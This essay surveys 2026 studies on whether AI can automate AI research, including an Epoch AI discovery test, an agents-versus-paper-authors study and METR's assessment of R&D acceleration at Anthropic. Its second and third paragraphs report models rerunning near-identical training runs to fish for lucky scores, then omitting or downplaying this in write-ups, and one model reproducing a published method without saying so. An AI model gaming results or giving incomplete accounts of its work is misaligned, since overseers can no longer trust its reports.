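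Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test of whether AI can make a discovery by itself. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and asked for a new technique for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a recent human paper, which neither model had seen, on a method for models to teach themselves from their mistakes.

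Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and at equal running times the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that used such results would have to pay people to check them.

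Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning it, but still fell short of the original. So the models have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as having them. The test covers only one discovery, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

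Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different design in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and had the papers' own authors review what the agents wrote. R&D World reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents could do the engineering, but they had trouble abandoning dead ends and judging what was good enough to publish. Members of the team write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, that if such bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up elsewhere would bring only a small overall gain, by Amdahl's law.

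Partial automation may nevertheless have sped up research considerably. METR studied Anthropic in October 2026. Its main finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

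Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of speed also doesn't show that an explosion has begun, because Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed, and a one-time gain from better tools can double the pace without making each later step faster than the last.

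Simpler indicators are harder to interpret. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate AI's effects. The amount of code written is also hard to interpret. Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if other work strictly limited research and coding took, for example, half of researchers' time, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. A much larger rise would suggest that the other work isn't a strict limit, unless researchers are writing more code of less value.

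Directly recording which tasks AI can do would be better than inferring this from time horizons. Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only totals. Epoch AI has published ratings from 0 to 5 for more than 60 AI research tasks, based on its staff's judgment. If Epoch AI or the companies repeated such ratings every few months, Tadepalli's capability measure would no longer depend on a curve fitted to 15 tasks.
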